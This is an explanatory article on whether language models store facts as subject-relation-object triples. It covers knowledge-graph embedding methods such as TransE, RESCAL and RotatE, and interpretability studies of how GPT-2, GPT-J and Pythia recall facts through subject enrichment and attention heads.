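# Knowledge graphs inside language models: whether facts are stored as subject-relation-object triples

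## Triples, knowledge graphs and what it would mean for a model to contain one

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Search engines, online shops and banks keep such graphs in databases, where people can inspect, query and correct individual facts. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also supply facts, but it acquired them while learning to predict the next piece of text, and they are stored somewhere in its billions of numerical weights. Researchers have been looking inside models to find out what form these facts take. One natural guess is that training produces something like a knowledge graph, with entities, relations and a way of getting from one entity to the next. Parts of that guess could be true and others false, so it has to be split into separate claims before anyone can test it.

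### Facts as triples

The three-part unit is a triple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, take the jazz musician Miles Davis as their example: (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). Put the tuba player Carol Jantsch in the subject's place and the same relation leads to a different object. With three more facts there is a small graph:

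- (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet)
- (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba)
- (Miles Davis, born in, Alton)
- (Alton, located in, Illinois)
- (Seattle, located in, Washington)

The graph has a dot for each person, place and instrument, and an arrow for each fact, running from subject to object and labelled with the relation. Two arrows leave Miles Davis, one for trumpet and one for Alton. Another arrow runs from Alton to Illinois. Alton is the object of one fact and the subject of another, which links the facts into a network. The other two facts share no dots with these three or with each other, though their relation labels also appear among these three.

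*A Survey on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) writes a graph as $\mathcal{G} = \{\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{F}\}$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of entities, $\mathcal{R}$ a set of relations and $\mathcal{F}$ a set of facts. Each fact is a triple $(h, r, t)$ of head, relation and tail. The example has eight entities, three relations and five facts. *Domain-specific Knowledge Graphs* (2020) gives (head, relation, tail) and (subject, predicate, object) as two names for the same thing. "Subject" and "object" are less ambiguous here, because "head" already means a component of the network in work on language models.

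*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020), a book-length tutorial, notes that the definition of a knowledge graph is still disputed and adopts a broad one, in which nodes represent entities and edges represent relations. A single edge, or triple, can record "Santiago is the capital of Chile", but not "All capitals are cities", which applies to every capital and so requires adding a rule to the graph. An edge labelled "flight" from Santiago to Arica also can't record the airline. The usual remedy is to add a node for the flight and connect it to both cities and the airline. So even if models do hold triples, that would account for only some of the statements they can produce.

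Wikidata is the standard real example of a free knowledge graph. Volunteers edit it, and the Wikimedia Foundation has hosted it since 2012. In 2025 it held about 116 million items and some 16 billion triples. Every item has a number starting with Q and every relation (called a "property") has one starting with P, so "milk is white" becomes (Q8495, P462, Q23444). Two items are labelled "Elvis Presley", the singer (Q303) and one of his albums (Q610926). Their numbers distinguish them in a query, whereas a language model receives only the name and the surrounding text.

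Relations in Wikidata also have their own pages. The page for "capital" (P36) includes a rule that a territory normally has just one capital. The same relation is used for every country, and editors can look it up and discuss it. The hard part of the question is whether anything inside a language model corresponds to P36.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called the hidden state. For facts, the most important hidden state is usually the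 one at the last token of the subject's name ("Davis" in "Miles Davis"), somewhere in the middle layers, and it is called the subject representation.

Each layer contains two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes how much each position should draw on the others, then copies a transformed version of their content across. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector up into a larger one, apply a simple nonlinear function, and multiply the result back down. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, attention mostly routes information, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. Apart from a rescaling step, one layer computes

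$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Both components add to the vector instead of overwriting it, so a hidden state equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers added at that position. This is why researchers can say that early layers add attributes to "Miles Davis", such as his instrument or his birthplace, a process they call enrichment.

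The unembedding follows the last layer. It is a matrix $W_U$ with one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the final hidden state gives every token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the input is "Miles Davis plays the", the token "trumpet" should get the highest score at the last position. Many names span several tokens, and experiments often check only the first, as Hernandez and colleagues do.

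In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's unembedding to its intermediate layers and called the method the logit lens. It computes $W_U h_\ell$ for a middle layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores, as if that layer were the last. For the fragment "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top candidate was "oreceptor" at some intermediate layers and "oregressive" only later. In most cases, the final answer already ranked high by the middle of the network.

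The lens works because successive layers tend to keep their vectors in roughly the same coordinates, and it fails where they don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows an example in which the lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the model GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens fixes this by learning a correction for each layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the newer Jacobian lens, which instead estimates the average effect of a hidden state on what the model will output, now or later in the text.

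The logit lens can also miss facts that the vector holds, because it reads the vector only for the next token. At the token "Davis", the most likely next word may be a verb or a comma, so the lens might not show "trumpet" even if the vector held it in full. The reverse error is also possible, since later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highly at layer 10 (*PatchLens*, 2026).

### Four claims of rising strength

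"The model contains a knowledge graph" can mean at least four things.

1. The model answers triple-shaped questions correctly.
2. The subject representation contains the object, in a form that a researcher can read out.
3. The relation is a separable component that works across subjects, and the model uses it.
4. Graph operations work: inverting a relation, chaining two relations, and changing one fact together with its consequences.

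Claim 1 is only about behaviour. A tester gives the model an unfinished sentence containing a subject and a relation, then checks how the model completes it, as in the LAMA test of 2019. Models clearly complete some such sentences correctly. GPT-J, a small open model from 2021, correctly completed 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples that Hernandez and colleagues gave it.

Testing claim 2 requires looking inside the model, usually with a probe, which is a small model trained to predict, say, a musician's instrument from the subject representation. If the probe succeeds on musicians it never saw in training, the information is probably in that representation. Barez and colleagues list several ways this method can mislead. A powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself, so a careful study trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels and counts only the difference in accuracy. The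 information may also be present without any later layer using it, and a probe can't detect whether it is used.

Claim 3 is the first claim distinctive to the graph hypothesis. It requires each relation to have a function $R$ such that $\mathbf{o} \approx R(\mathbf{s})$ whenever the triple $(s, r, o)$ holds, where $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{o}$ are the vectors for subject and object. The same function must work for Miles Davis, Carol Jantsch and musicians whose data weren't used to find it. The simplest candidate is a linear relational embedding, which is a matrix and an offset for each relation. The model must also compute its answer in this way, or nearly so. To check that, a researcher uses $R$ to work out how the vector for Miles Davis would have to change for "trumpet" to become "guitar", makes the change, and sees whether the model's output changes to "guitar".

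A function can pass most of these tests and still not be a relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) argue that such functions tend to extract coarse properties. For example, the functions for "country of capital city" and "country of food" both seem to extract the country associated with the subject, whereas Wikidata would treat these as two different relations.

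Claim 4 holds almost automatically in a graph database. The query languages that Hogan and colleagues describe build paths from edge labels. Their basic operations include the inverse $r^-$, which follows an edge backwards, and the concatenation $r_1 \cdot r_2$, which follows one edge and then another. In the five-fact graph, the inverse of "plays the instrument" leads from tuba to Carol Jantsch, and "born in" followed by "located in" leads from Miles Davis to Illinois. If an editor replaces Alton with Seattle in the third triple, the same path leads to Washington, even though the editor changed nothing about states, and Davis's link to the trumpet stays the same.

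Claim 3 doesn't guarantee any of this. Thousands of musicians share the object "trumpet", so a function from players to instruments discards most of the information needed to get from an instrument back to a player. Chaining is also uncertain, because the functions that Hernandez and colleagues study take a vector from a middle layer and return one from the end of the network, where the model is about to output a word. The vector returned for "Alton" may not be a valid input for "located in".

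### Why correct answers do not show a relation

Suppose a program consists only of a long table of memorised sentences. Given "Miles Davis plays the", it finds the row that begins with those words and prints the rest. If the table is long enough, the program passes every test of claim 1. Yet no single part of it represents the relation "plays the instrument". The words occur in thousands of independent rows, so there is no one component that could be removed to make the program fail on all musicians together, or applied to a musician who isn't in the table.

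For 1,000 musicians, ten relations and five ways of phrasing each relation, the sentence table needs 50,000 rows, while a graph needs 10,000 triples and 50 sentence templates. Adding a new phrasing for one relation takes 1,000 more rows in the table but only one more template with the graph.

A transformer is not literally such a table, since it can handle phrasings that never occur in its training text. This doesn't show that it has a function for each relation, and a result for GPT-J gives some reason to doubt it. GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, but none of the linear functions they tried for this relation matched the model's own answers more than 6% of the time. The model may still use a more complicated function. They suspect one that spans several layers, perhaps because there are so many possible answers. Claim 1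 holds for those companies, but the study did not find the component that claim 3 requires.

Which claim is true matters a good deal to someone trying to interpret a model. The same dataset includes biases in triple form, such as (doctor, has gender, man). If the model computes "has gender" with one function, an auditor can apply that function to the vectors of several hundred occupations and get a list of the gender the model associates with each. If the auditor can rely only on claim 1, they have to ask about each occupation in each phrasing and hope that untested phrasings give similar results. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

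The difference between the sentence table and the graph matters more when a fact needs correcting. To fix a wrong instrument in the table, someone must find all five rows, and if they miss one, the program will give contradictory answers depending on how the question is phrased. In the graph, a single edit corrects the fact and everything that depends on it. A model for which claims 3 and 4 held could be corrected in the same way as the graph. Claim 3 alone would not be enough because, as Barez and colleagues stress, finding and causally confirming a mechanism does not by itself bring reliable control over the behaviour. One reason is the hydra effect, in which other components can partly compensate when one is disabled.

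## How graph embeddings turn a relation into an operation on vectors

Claim 3 requires each relation to have a function $R$ that maps a subject's vector to its object's vector. Researchers were designing such functions well before anyone looked for them in language models, because real knowledge graphs are missing triples. For instance, a graph might record the city where someone was born but not the country, even though the city determines the country. Filling in missing triples is called link prediction.

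Knowledge graph embedding is a common way to fill in missing triples. A program gives every entity a vector and every relation an operation on vectors, with all the numbers random at first. It then adjusts the numbers until the triples in the graph score higher than false ones, which it makes by swapping the subject or the object for a random entity. After training, it can complete (Germany, has capital, ?) by trying every entity as the object and ranking them by score. Methods differ mainly in the operation, which determines what kinds of relation the vectors can express.

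### A matrix for each relation

Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, used a matrix $W$ for each relation, so that $\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s}$. Simply minimising the distance between $W\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{o}$ doesn't work, because the program can bring it to zero by setting every vector to zero. They instead maximised the probability of the right object compared with all the other entities $v$:

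$$P(o \mid s, r) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert W_r\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{o}\rVert^2)}{\sum_v \exp(-\lVert W_r\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{v}\rVert^2)}.$$

One test used the digits 0 to 9 as entities and operations such as "+3" as relations, with sums wrapping round after 9. A person could solve this by hand by placing the digits 36 degrees apart on a circle and making "+3" a rotation of 108 degrees. Then "+1" followed by "+3" is the same rotation as "+4", and "−3" undoes "+3". Given 70 of the 90 possible triples, the program found an equivalent solution, with the digits in a different order round the circle, and completed all 90 correctly.

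They also tried two family trees with 112 triples. Using three-dimensional vectors, the program correctly completed 12 triples that they had withheld. It also named both aunts of a boy called Colin when the training data left out who his aunts were. It had to infer the "aunt" relation from other people's aunts, and Colin's place in the family from his other relatives. This is a very small example of the behaviour that claim 3 describes.

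### A translation in two dimensions

A matrix for vectors of length $k$ has $k^2$ numbers, which adds up when a graph has thousands of relations. TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, needs only $k$. Each relation is a vector $\mathbf{r}$, and the rule is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{r} \approx \mathbf{o}$. Suppose that training has produced these positions:

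| Country | Vector | Capital | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 1) | Paris | (1, 4) |
| Japan | (2, −1) | Tokyo | (2, 2) |
| Germany | (3, 1) | Berlin | (3.1, 3.9) |

The relation "has capital" is the vector (0, 3), which leads from France to Paris and from Japan to Tokyo. The graph may lack the triple for Germany, but adding (0, 3) to Germany's vector still gives a predicted position for its capital, (3, 4). Berlin, whose position comes from other facts about it, is 0.14 away from that point, while Paris is 2 away and Tokyo 2.24, so Berlin ranks first as the answer. Subtracting (0, 3) leads from a capital back to its country. Adding the vectors of two relations gives the vector for following one relation and then the other.

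The vector for "in continent" should take both France and Germany to Europe, but they are 2 apart, and adding the same vector to both leaves them 2 apart. The best compromise puts Europe halfway between the two results, 1 away from each. The error disappears only if France and Germany have the same vector, but then "has capital" leads from both to a single point, so Paris and Berlin must also have the same vector.

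A symmetric relation such as "borders" causes a similar problem. If France + $\mathbf{b}$ = Germany and Germany + $\mathbf{b}$ = France, then $2\mathbf{b} = 0$, so $\mathbf{b}$ is zero and the two countries again share one position. *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning* (2017) shows that both directions get equal scores under a weaker condition, which is that $\mathbf{b}$ is perpendicular to the difference between the two countries' vectors. Setting $\mathbf{b}$ to (0, 1) meets this condition for France and Germany, but every other pair of neighbours adds another constraint.

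Bordes and colleagues measured the effect on FB15k, a set of about 15,000 entities from the knowledge graph Freebase. For relations in which many subjects share an object, TransE ranked the correct object among its top ten in 66.7% of tests, but the correct subject in only 18.2%. The translation isn't the only cause of this gap, since finding one particular subject among many is hard for any method. In a later comparison in *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019), a method that has no trouble with shared objects still scored 95.2% on objects but only 69.2% on subjects.

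### Scoring a pair instead of computing the object

A matrix can handle the continents, because it can discard information. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second. It sends France and Germany to (0, 1) and Japan to (0, −1), so Europe and Asia can go there, and no countries have to merge. The price is that $W$ has no inverse. Starting from Europe at (0, 1), nothing in the matrix leads back to France rather than Germany.

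RESCAL, the method in *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data* (Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel, 2011), avoids this by scoring a subject and an object together, as $\mathbf{s}^\top M \mathbf{o}$. This is closely related to the linear map. *Analogical Inference for Multi-Relational Embeddings* (2017) explains that $M$ can be read as moving the subject to somewhere near the object, with the score measuring how well the two agree. With the matrix above as $M$, France scores 1 with Europe and −1 with Asia. The transpose $M^\top$ gives the same scores with subject and object swapped, so it represents the inverse relation "contains country". Starting from Europe, it correctly scores France and Germany at 1 and Japan at −1, even though $M$ has no inverse.

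RESCAL also gives each entity one vector, whether it appears as subject or object, which lets information pass along chains of triples. Nickel and colleagues removed the party membership of some US presidents and vice presidents and had several methods predict it. Running mates usually belong to the same party, so the missing party could often be inferred from the running mate's. RESCAL scored 0.78 out of a possible 1, while a factorisation that keeps separate vectors for subjects and objects scored 0.44.

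RESCAL's drawback is its size. In tests by Bordes and colleagues, it needed about 88 million numbers for FB15k, while TransE needed 0.8 million. Yang, Yih and colleagues reduced the count in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014) by keeping only the diagonal of $M$. Their method, known as DistMult, scores a triple as $\sum_i r_i s_i o_i$. Swapping $s$ and $o$ doesn't change this sum, so DistMult treats every relation as symmetric. The continent matrix is diagonal, so it also gives (Europe, in continent, France) a score of 1.

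This did surprisingly little harm on Freebase. DistMult ranked the right entity in its top ten in 57.7% of tests, compared with 51.9% for full matrices and 53.9% for TransE. Sun and colleagues explain that although DistMult gives (Obama, nationality, USA) and (USA, nationality, Obama) the same score, the second triple is easy to rule out because a country can't have a nationality. Reversed triples are harder to rule out in WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, because nearly all its entities are of the same kind. For example, its relation "hypernym" links a word to a broader one, such as "trumpet" to "instrument", and reversing that triple makes it false.

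Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, used complex numbers to make the score depend on direction again. Their method, ComplEx, scores a triple as $\mathrm{Re}\left(\sum_i r_i s_i \bar{o}_i\right)$, where the bar flips the sign of the object's imaginary part and Re keeps the real part of the result. For example, if "older than" is $r = i$ in one dimension, with Ann at 1 and Ben at $i$, then (Ann, older than, Ben) scores 1 and the reverse scores −1. If $r$ is a real number, both directions get the same score, which suits a symmetric relation such as "borders". On "hypernym", Trouillon and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right entity always comes first) of 0.953 for ComplEx, 0.791 for DistMult and 0.446 for TransE. On the symmetric relation "similar to", ComplEx and DistMult both reached 1.000 and TransE reached 0.244.

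RotatE goes back to computing the object. The rule is $\mathbf{o} \approx \mathbf{r} \circ \mathbf{s}$, where $\circ$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and every $r_i$ is a complex number of size 1, so each coordinate of the subject turns by a fixed angle. Half a turn can represent a symmetric relation. If France is at $1+i$ and Germany at $-1-i$, a half turn for "borders" takes each to the other. Turning back by the same angle inverts a relation, and chaining relations adds their angles. In a model trained on WordNet, Sun and colleagues found that the angles for "similar to" were all 0 or 180 degrees, and that those for "hypernym" and its inverse, "hyponym", added up to 0 or 360. But a rotation can't take two different points to the same point, so Poland, which also borders Germany, would need the same vector as France.

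### What each form can express

| Method | Rule or score | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition | Many-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relational embedding | $W\mathbf{s} \approx \mathbf{o}$ | if $W^2 = I$ | $W^{-1}$, if it exists | $W_2W_1$ | yes |
| TransE | $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{r} \approx \mathbf{o}$ | no | $-\mathbf{r}$ | $\mathbf{r}_1 + \mathbf{r}_2$ | no |
| RESCAL | $\mathbf{s}^\top M\mathbf{o}$ | if $M = M^\top$ | $M^\top$ | $M_1M_2$, conditional | yes |
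| DistMult | $\sum_i r_i s_i o_i$ | always | no | conditional | yes |
| ComplEx | $\mathrm{Re}(\sum_i r_i s_i \bar{o}_i)$ | if $\mathbf{r}$ is real | $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ | conditional | yes |
| RotatE | $\mathbf{r} \circ \mathbf{s} \approx \mathbf{o}$ | if every $r_i = \pm 1$ | $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ | $\mathbf{r}_1 \circ \mathbf{r}_2$ | no |

A "no" under many-to-one means subjects with the same object would have to share a vector. In practice the vectors only need to be close enough for the model to rank candidates correctly, so TransE and RotatE still predict many such triples correctly.

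Composition is "conditional" for the three scoring methods because a triple can score highly when $\mathbf{s}^\top M$ points only roughly toward the object, and a second matrix can then magnify the error. Sun and colleagues therefore list DistMult and ComplEx as unable to compose relations. Yang and colleagues concede that the condition may not hold in their own models, but they multiplied relation matrices and looked for a third relation close to the product. This recovered rules such as "a person born in a place has the nationality of the country that place is in". These rules predicted unseen facts more accurately than those found by AMIE, a program that searches the graph itself.

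The table leaves out the order of composition. Adding vectors gives the same result in either order, as do adding angles and multiplying diagonal matrices. TransE, RotatE, DistMult and ComplEx therefore can't distinguish a father's mother from a mother's father if they represent each chain by combining its two relations. Full matrices can distinguish them because $W_2W_1$ and $W_1W_2$ are usually different.

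Benchmark scores are a poor guide to which form is right. In the tables of Sun and colleagues, DistMult and RotatE have nearly equal mean reciprocal ranks on FB15k (0.798 and 0.797), although DistMult ignores direction. On WordNet, DistMult scores 0.797 and RotatE 0.949. Scores also depend a good deal on training. When Sun and colleagues retrained TransE with their own procedure, its score on FB15k rose from 0.463 to 0.735.

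### What to look for in a language model

Each form predicts something different about the hidden states of a model that used it.

- With TransE's translation, the difference between the vectors for Paris and France would be nearly the same as that between Tokyo and Japan. Adding it to a country that played no part in the calculation would give that country's capital.
- With a linear map, a single matrix per relation would carry unseen subjects to their objects. For a relation like "in continent", it would discard most of what distinguishes one country from another.
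- With RESCAL's form, a matrix would separate true pairs from false ones, its transpose would do so for the inverse relation, and products of matrices would work for chains.
- With DistMult's form, the matrices for all relations would be diagonal in one shared set of coordinates, and swapping subject and object would never change a score.
- With ComplEx's form, coordinates would come in pairs, and each relation would have a part that ignores direction and a part that changes sign when subject and object swap places.
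- With RotatE's form, coordinates would also come in pairs, and each pair would turn by an angle that depends only on the relation. Subject and object would have the same length in every pair.

There is some evidence for two of these operations in transformers. Hernandez and colleagues found that a matrix plus an offset matched GPT-J's answers better than a translation did. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues found RESCAL's form in some small transformers they trained on facts about invented families.

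However, the success of graph embeddings on Freebase and WordNet is not evidence about language models, because the embeddings' designers built their structure in. A graph embedding has a separate slot for every relation, and its training rewards only vectors that fit the chosen rule. A language model has no such slots and is trained only to predict the next token, so it would develop an operator for "has capital" only if that improved its predictions. This could happen, since Bordes and colleagues note that earlier word vectors, learned from plain text, already represented "capital of" as a translation, "coincidentally rather than willingly". They designed TransE to enforce this pattern.

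In a language model, then, the researcher has to supply the operator and check whether it fits, and a good fit is easy to get. The largest GPT-2 uses vectors of 1,600 numbers, so a matrix that maps one vector to another has 2.56 million adjustable entries. It can map 100 subjects exactly to any 100 objects, even randomly chosen ones, as long as no subject's vector is a weighted sum of the others. Claim 3 therefore includes a test on unseen subjects.

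## How a model gets from a subject's name to the requested fact

A matrix that fits a model's vectors may describe a pattern the model never uses, so it helps to look first at what the model does with a prompt. In the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject comes before the relation, and the model has to produce "Italy" at the last token, "of". Only attention heads move information between positions, so they must carry information from "Colosseum" to "of".

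*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps. Early layers add facts about the subject to its vector. Information about the relation then moves to the last position. Finally, attention heads extract the requested fact from the subject's vector. The evidence came from about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly, so the account covers only successful recall. Later work supports the first step in newer models but suggests that the extraction is less like a lookup.

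### Enriching the subject

At the token "Colosseum", the model can't compute anything specific to the question, because it can't use information from later tokens and the word "country" comes later. The information the layers add at "Colosseum" therefore has to be usable for any question that might follow.

To measure what the layers add to the subject representation, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to it and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They counted how many of these tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", layer 40 of GPT-2 gives "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For the American football player Joe Montana, layer 22 of GPT-J gives "NFL" and "quarterback". At the last token of the name, the share of related tokens rises through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. Averaging the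 input vectors of the name's tokens gives a share of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers add most of the related tokens.

This is a loose measure of facts. A token counts if it occurs in text about the subject, even if it isn't the object of any triple. For example, "armor" counts for Iron Man, though it isn't an obvious answer to a question about him. The list also has no relation labels, so if "Rome" and "Italy" both rank highly at "Colosseum", it doesn't show which is the city and which is the country.

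In GPT-2, the MLP layers add most of the subject-related information to the representation of the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues set the MLP output at that token to zero for ten layers in a row and measured the share of related tokens at layer 40. Zeroing the early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

It is much harder to establish how the MLP layers turn a name into facts. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this neuron by neuron for one relation, the sport an athlete plays. They isolated five MLP layers that could produce the right sport from the name with 86% accuracy, but reported that they mostly failed to explain how the neurons do it.

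Newer models also enrich the subject's hidden state. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained a linear probe for each relation to predict the object from that hidden state, and tested it on subjects left out of training. Across the models studied, including Qwen3-14B, the probes worked best in the second half of the network, and much better there than on the input vectors.

The component that adds the facts seems to vary between models, though. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) ran interventions on GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The early MLP layers mattered most in GPT models, as Geva and colleagues had found, but attention mattered more in Qwen-based models.

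### Getting the answer to the last position

A head "attends" to the positions it gives high weights. Geva and colleagues set chosen weights to zero so that the last position could no longer draw on the subject directly. They did this for nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked at one layer might otherwise reach the last position at the next.

Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The subject mattered in later layers than the other words did, whether it came before or after the relation in the sentence. In the Colosseum prompt, the last position would therefore take in "is in the country of" before it draws on "Colosseum".

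This order suggests that the last position already holds the relation and uses it as a query to pick out one fact from the enriched subject. To see whether the attention heads deliver that fact, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to what each attention layer adds at the last position. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2, at least one attention layer's addition had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer had ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads did more than pass on that vector's top token.

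Extraction by the attention heads also depended on the enrichment of the subject's vector. When Geva and colleagues gave the heads the vector from an early layer instead, the share of prompts in which they extracted an attribute fell by up to half.

None of this shows that the relation selects the fact. When the last position couldn't attend to the words outside the subject, the share of prompts with an extraction fell from 68.2% to 31.5%. The model might have lost the query that selects the fact, but those words might also supply part of the answer directly, since "country" alone is a reason to expect "Italy", "France" or "Spain". Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing which words each attention head's contribution comes from.

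### Adding up contributions

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) traced the contributions in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts for ten relations, including the Colosseum prompt.

Their method relies on the fact that a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. The unembedding is linear apart from a rescaling step, so it can be applied to each part of the sum separately. The contribution of position $j$ to the logit of token $o$ is

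$$c_j(o) = A_j\,\mathbf{w}_o^\top W_{VO}\,\mathbf{h}_j.$$

Here $A_j$ is the head's attention weight on that position and $\mathbf{h}_j$ is the hidden state there. $W_{VO}$ is the matrix the head applies to what it copies, and $\mathbf{w}_o$ is the row of the unembedding for token $o$. Summing $c_j$(Italy) over the tokens of "The Colosseum" gives the subject's contribution, and summing it over "is in the country of" gives the relation's contribution.

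With this split, Chughtai and colleagues distinguished four kinds of contribution at the last position:

- **Subject heads** take at least ten times as much of the answer's logit from the subject as from the relation. They raise facts about the Colosseum.
- **Relation heads** have the opposite ratio. They raise many countries and don't favour Italy.
- **Mixed heads** fall in between and do some of both.
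- **MLP layers** also raise many countries without favouring Italy.

The factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and mixed heads in particular have no sharp boundary.

Each contribution raises the logits of some tokens, and the answer gets the largest total because several contributions raise it. For example, given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one mixed head in layer 22 adds 1.082 to the logit of "games" and 1.026 to that of "basketball" from the relation words, so the relation alone would favor "games". The subject adds another 0.397 to "basketball" and less to "games". In total, the head adds 1.427 to "basketball" and 1.354 to "games".

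The top three answers for the Colosseum fit this picture. Italy ranks first and is the only one with strong support from both the subject and the relation. Albania, in second place, is a country with no special connection to the Colosseum. Rome, in third, is connected to the Colosseum but isn't a country.

Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares exclude several components that lower the logit. Chughtai and colleagues then removed each kind of component in turn and measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability. They cut only the direct path to the output, so that later components couldn't compensate. For the country prompts, the loss rose by 250% without subject heads, 710% without relation heads, 375% without mixed heads and 207% without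 MLP layers. The balance differs between relations, and for sports, removing the subject heads raised the loss by only 17%.

Subject heads also "misfire". Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some head still raises "basketball", although the prompt asks for a country. In the formula, the relation words can change a subject head's contribution for a given subject vector only through the attention weight $A_j$, so a head that attends strongly to "Michael Jordan" whatever the question is adds "basketball" every time. When Chughtai and colleagues applied another sports head to the Colosseum's vector, it gave "fight". Such errors do little harm, because the relation heads for a country question don't also raise "basketball" or "fight".

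Relation heads can be just as imprecise. The strongest one for "plays the sport of" promotes "football", "tennis" and "cricket", but also "roles", "violin" and "ballet". It seems to cover things that someone can play, not only sports.

### Whether adding votes applies a relation

If subject and relation contribute independently, the logit of a candidate object is

$$\text{logit}(o) = a_s(o) + b_r(o),$$

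where $a_s$ depends only on the subject and $b_r$ only on the relation. In this scheme the relation amounts to a list of plausible objects, with the same scores for every subject. It may seem too simple to count as an operation, but TransE works in the same way. TransE ranks candidates by their distance from $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r}$, and expanding the squared distance gives

$$-\lVert \mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{o}\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{o} + 2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{o} - \lVert\mathbf{o}\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r}\rVert^2.$$

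The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The remaining terms are a contribution from the subject, one from the relation and a fixed adjustment for each object.

Adding votes therefore can complete many triples, but it fails when two relations share their possible objects. Suppose Ann was born in Rome and died in Paris, while Ben was born in Paris and died in Rome. Let $a$ be the lead that a person's name gives Rome over Paris, and $b$ the lead that a relation gives it. Four correct answers require

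$$a_{\text{Ann}} + b_{\text{born}} > 0, \qquad a_{\text{Ben}} + b_{\text{died}} > 0,$$
$$a_{\text{Ann}} + b_{\text{died}} < 0, \qquad a_{\text{Ben}} + b_{\text{born}} < 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities in the top row implies that the sum of all four leads is positive, but adding the two in the bottom row implies that the same sum is negative. No choice of numbers therefore satisfies all four inequalities, whereas a graph can represent this case with four triples.

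In the dataset of Chughtai and colleagues, no subject has two facts of the same category under different relations. An athlete may have a sport, a league and a country, but never two countries. Their results show that addition accounts for much of the model's recall when the relation's category is enough to single out one of the subject's facts. They can't show that addition is enough to distinguish a person's birthplace from their place of death.

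For those, the relation has to change what the heads take from the subject. Suppose one head extracts birthplaces, another extracts places of death, and the relation words determine how strongly each attends to the subject. Together they add

$$\left(\sum_h A_h(r)\,W_{VO}^{h}\right)\mathbf{s}$$

to the last position, where $h$ runs over the heads. The part in brackets is a matrix that depends on the relation, so this would be a linear relation operator of the kind claim 3 calls for, assembled from heads as the model needs it. It is also a concrete version of the query that Geva and colleagues proposed.

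Chughtai and colleagues looked for such switching and found only a handful of cases, all involving countries. For instance, one head in layer 17 attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city. They judged the mechanism relatively unimportant in their examples. The weights can also depend on the subject, which the formula does not account for. For example, their basketball head attends less to athletes who play other sports.

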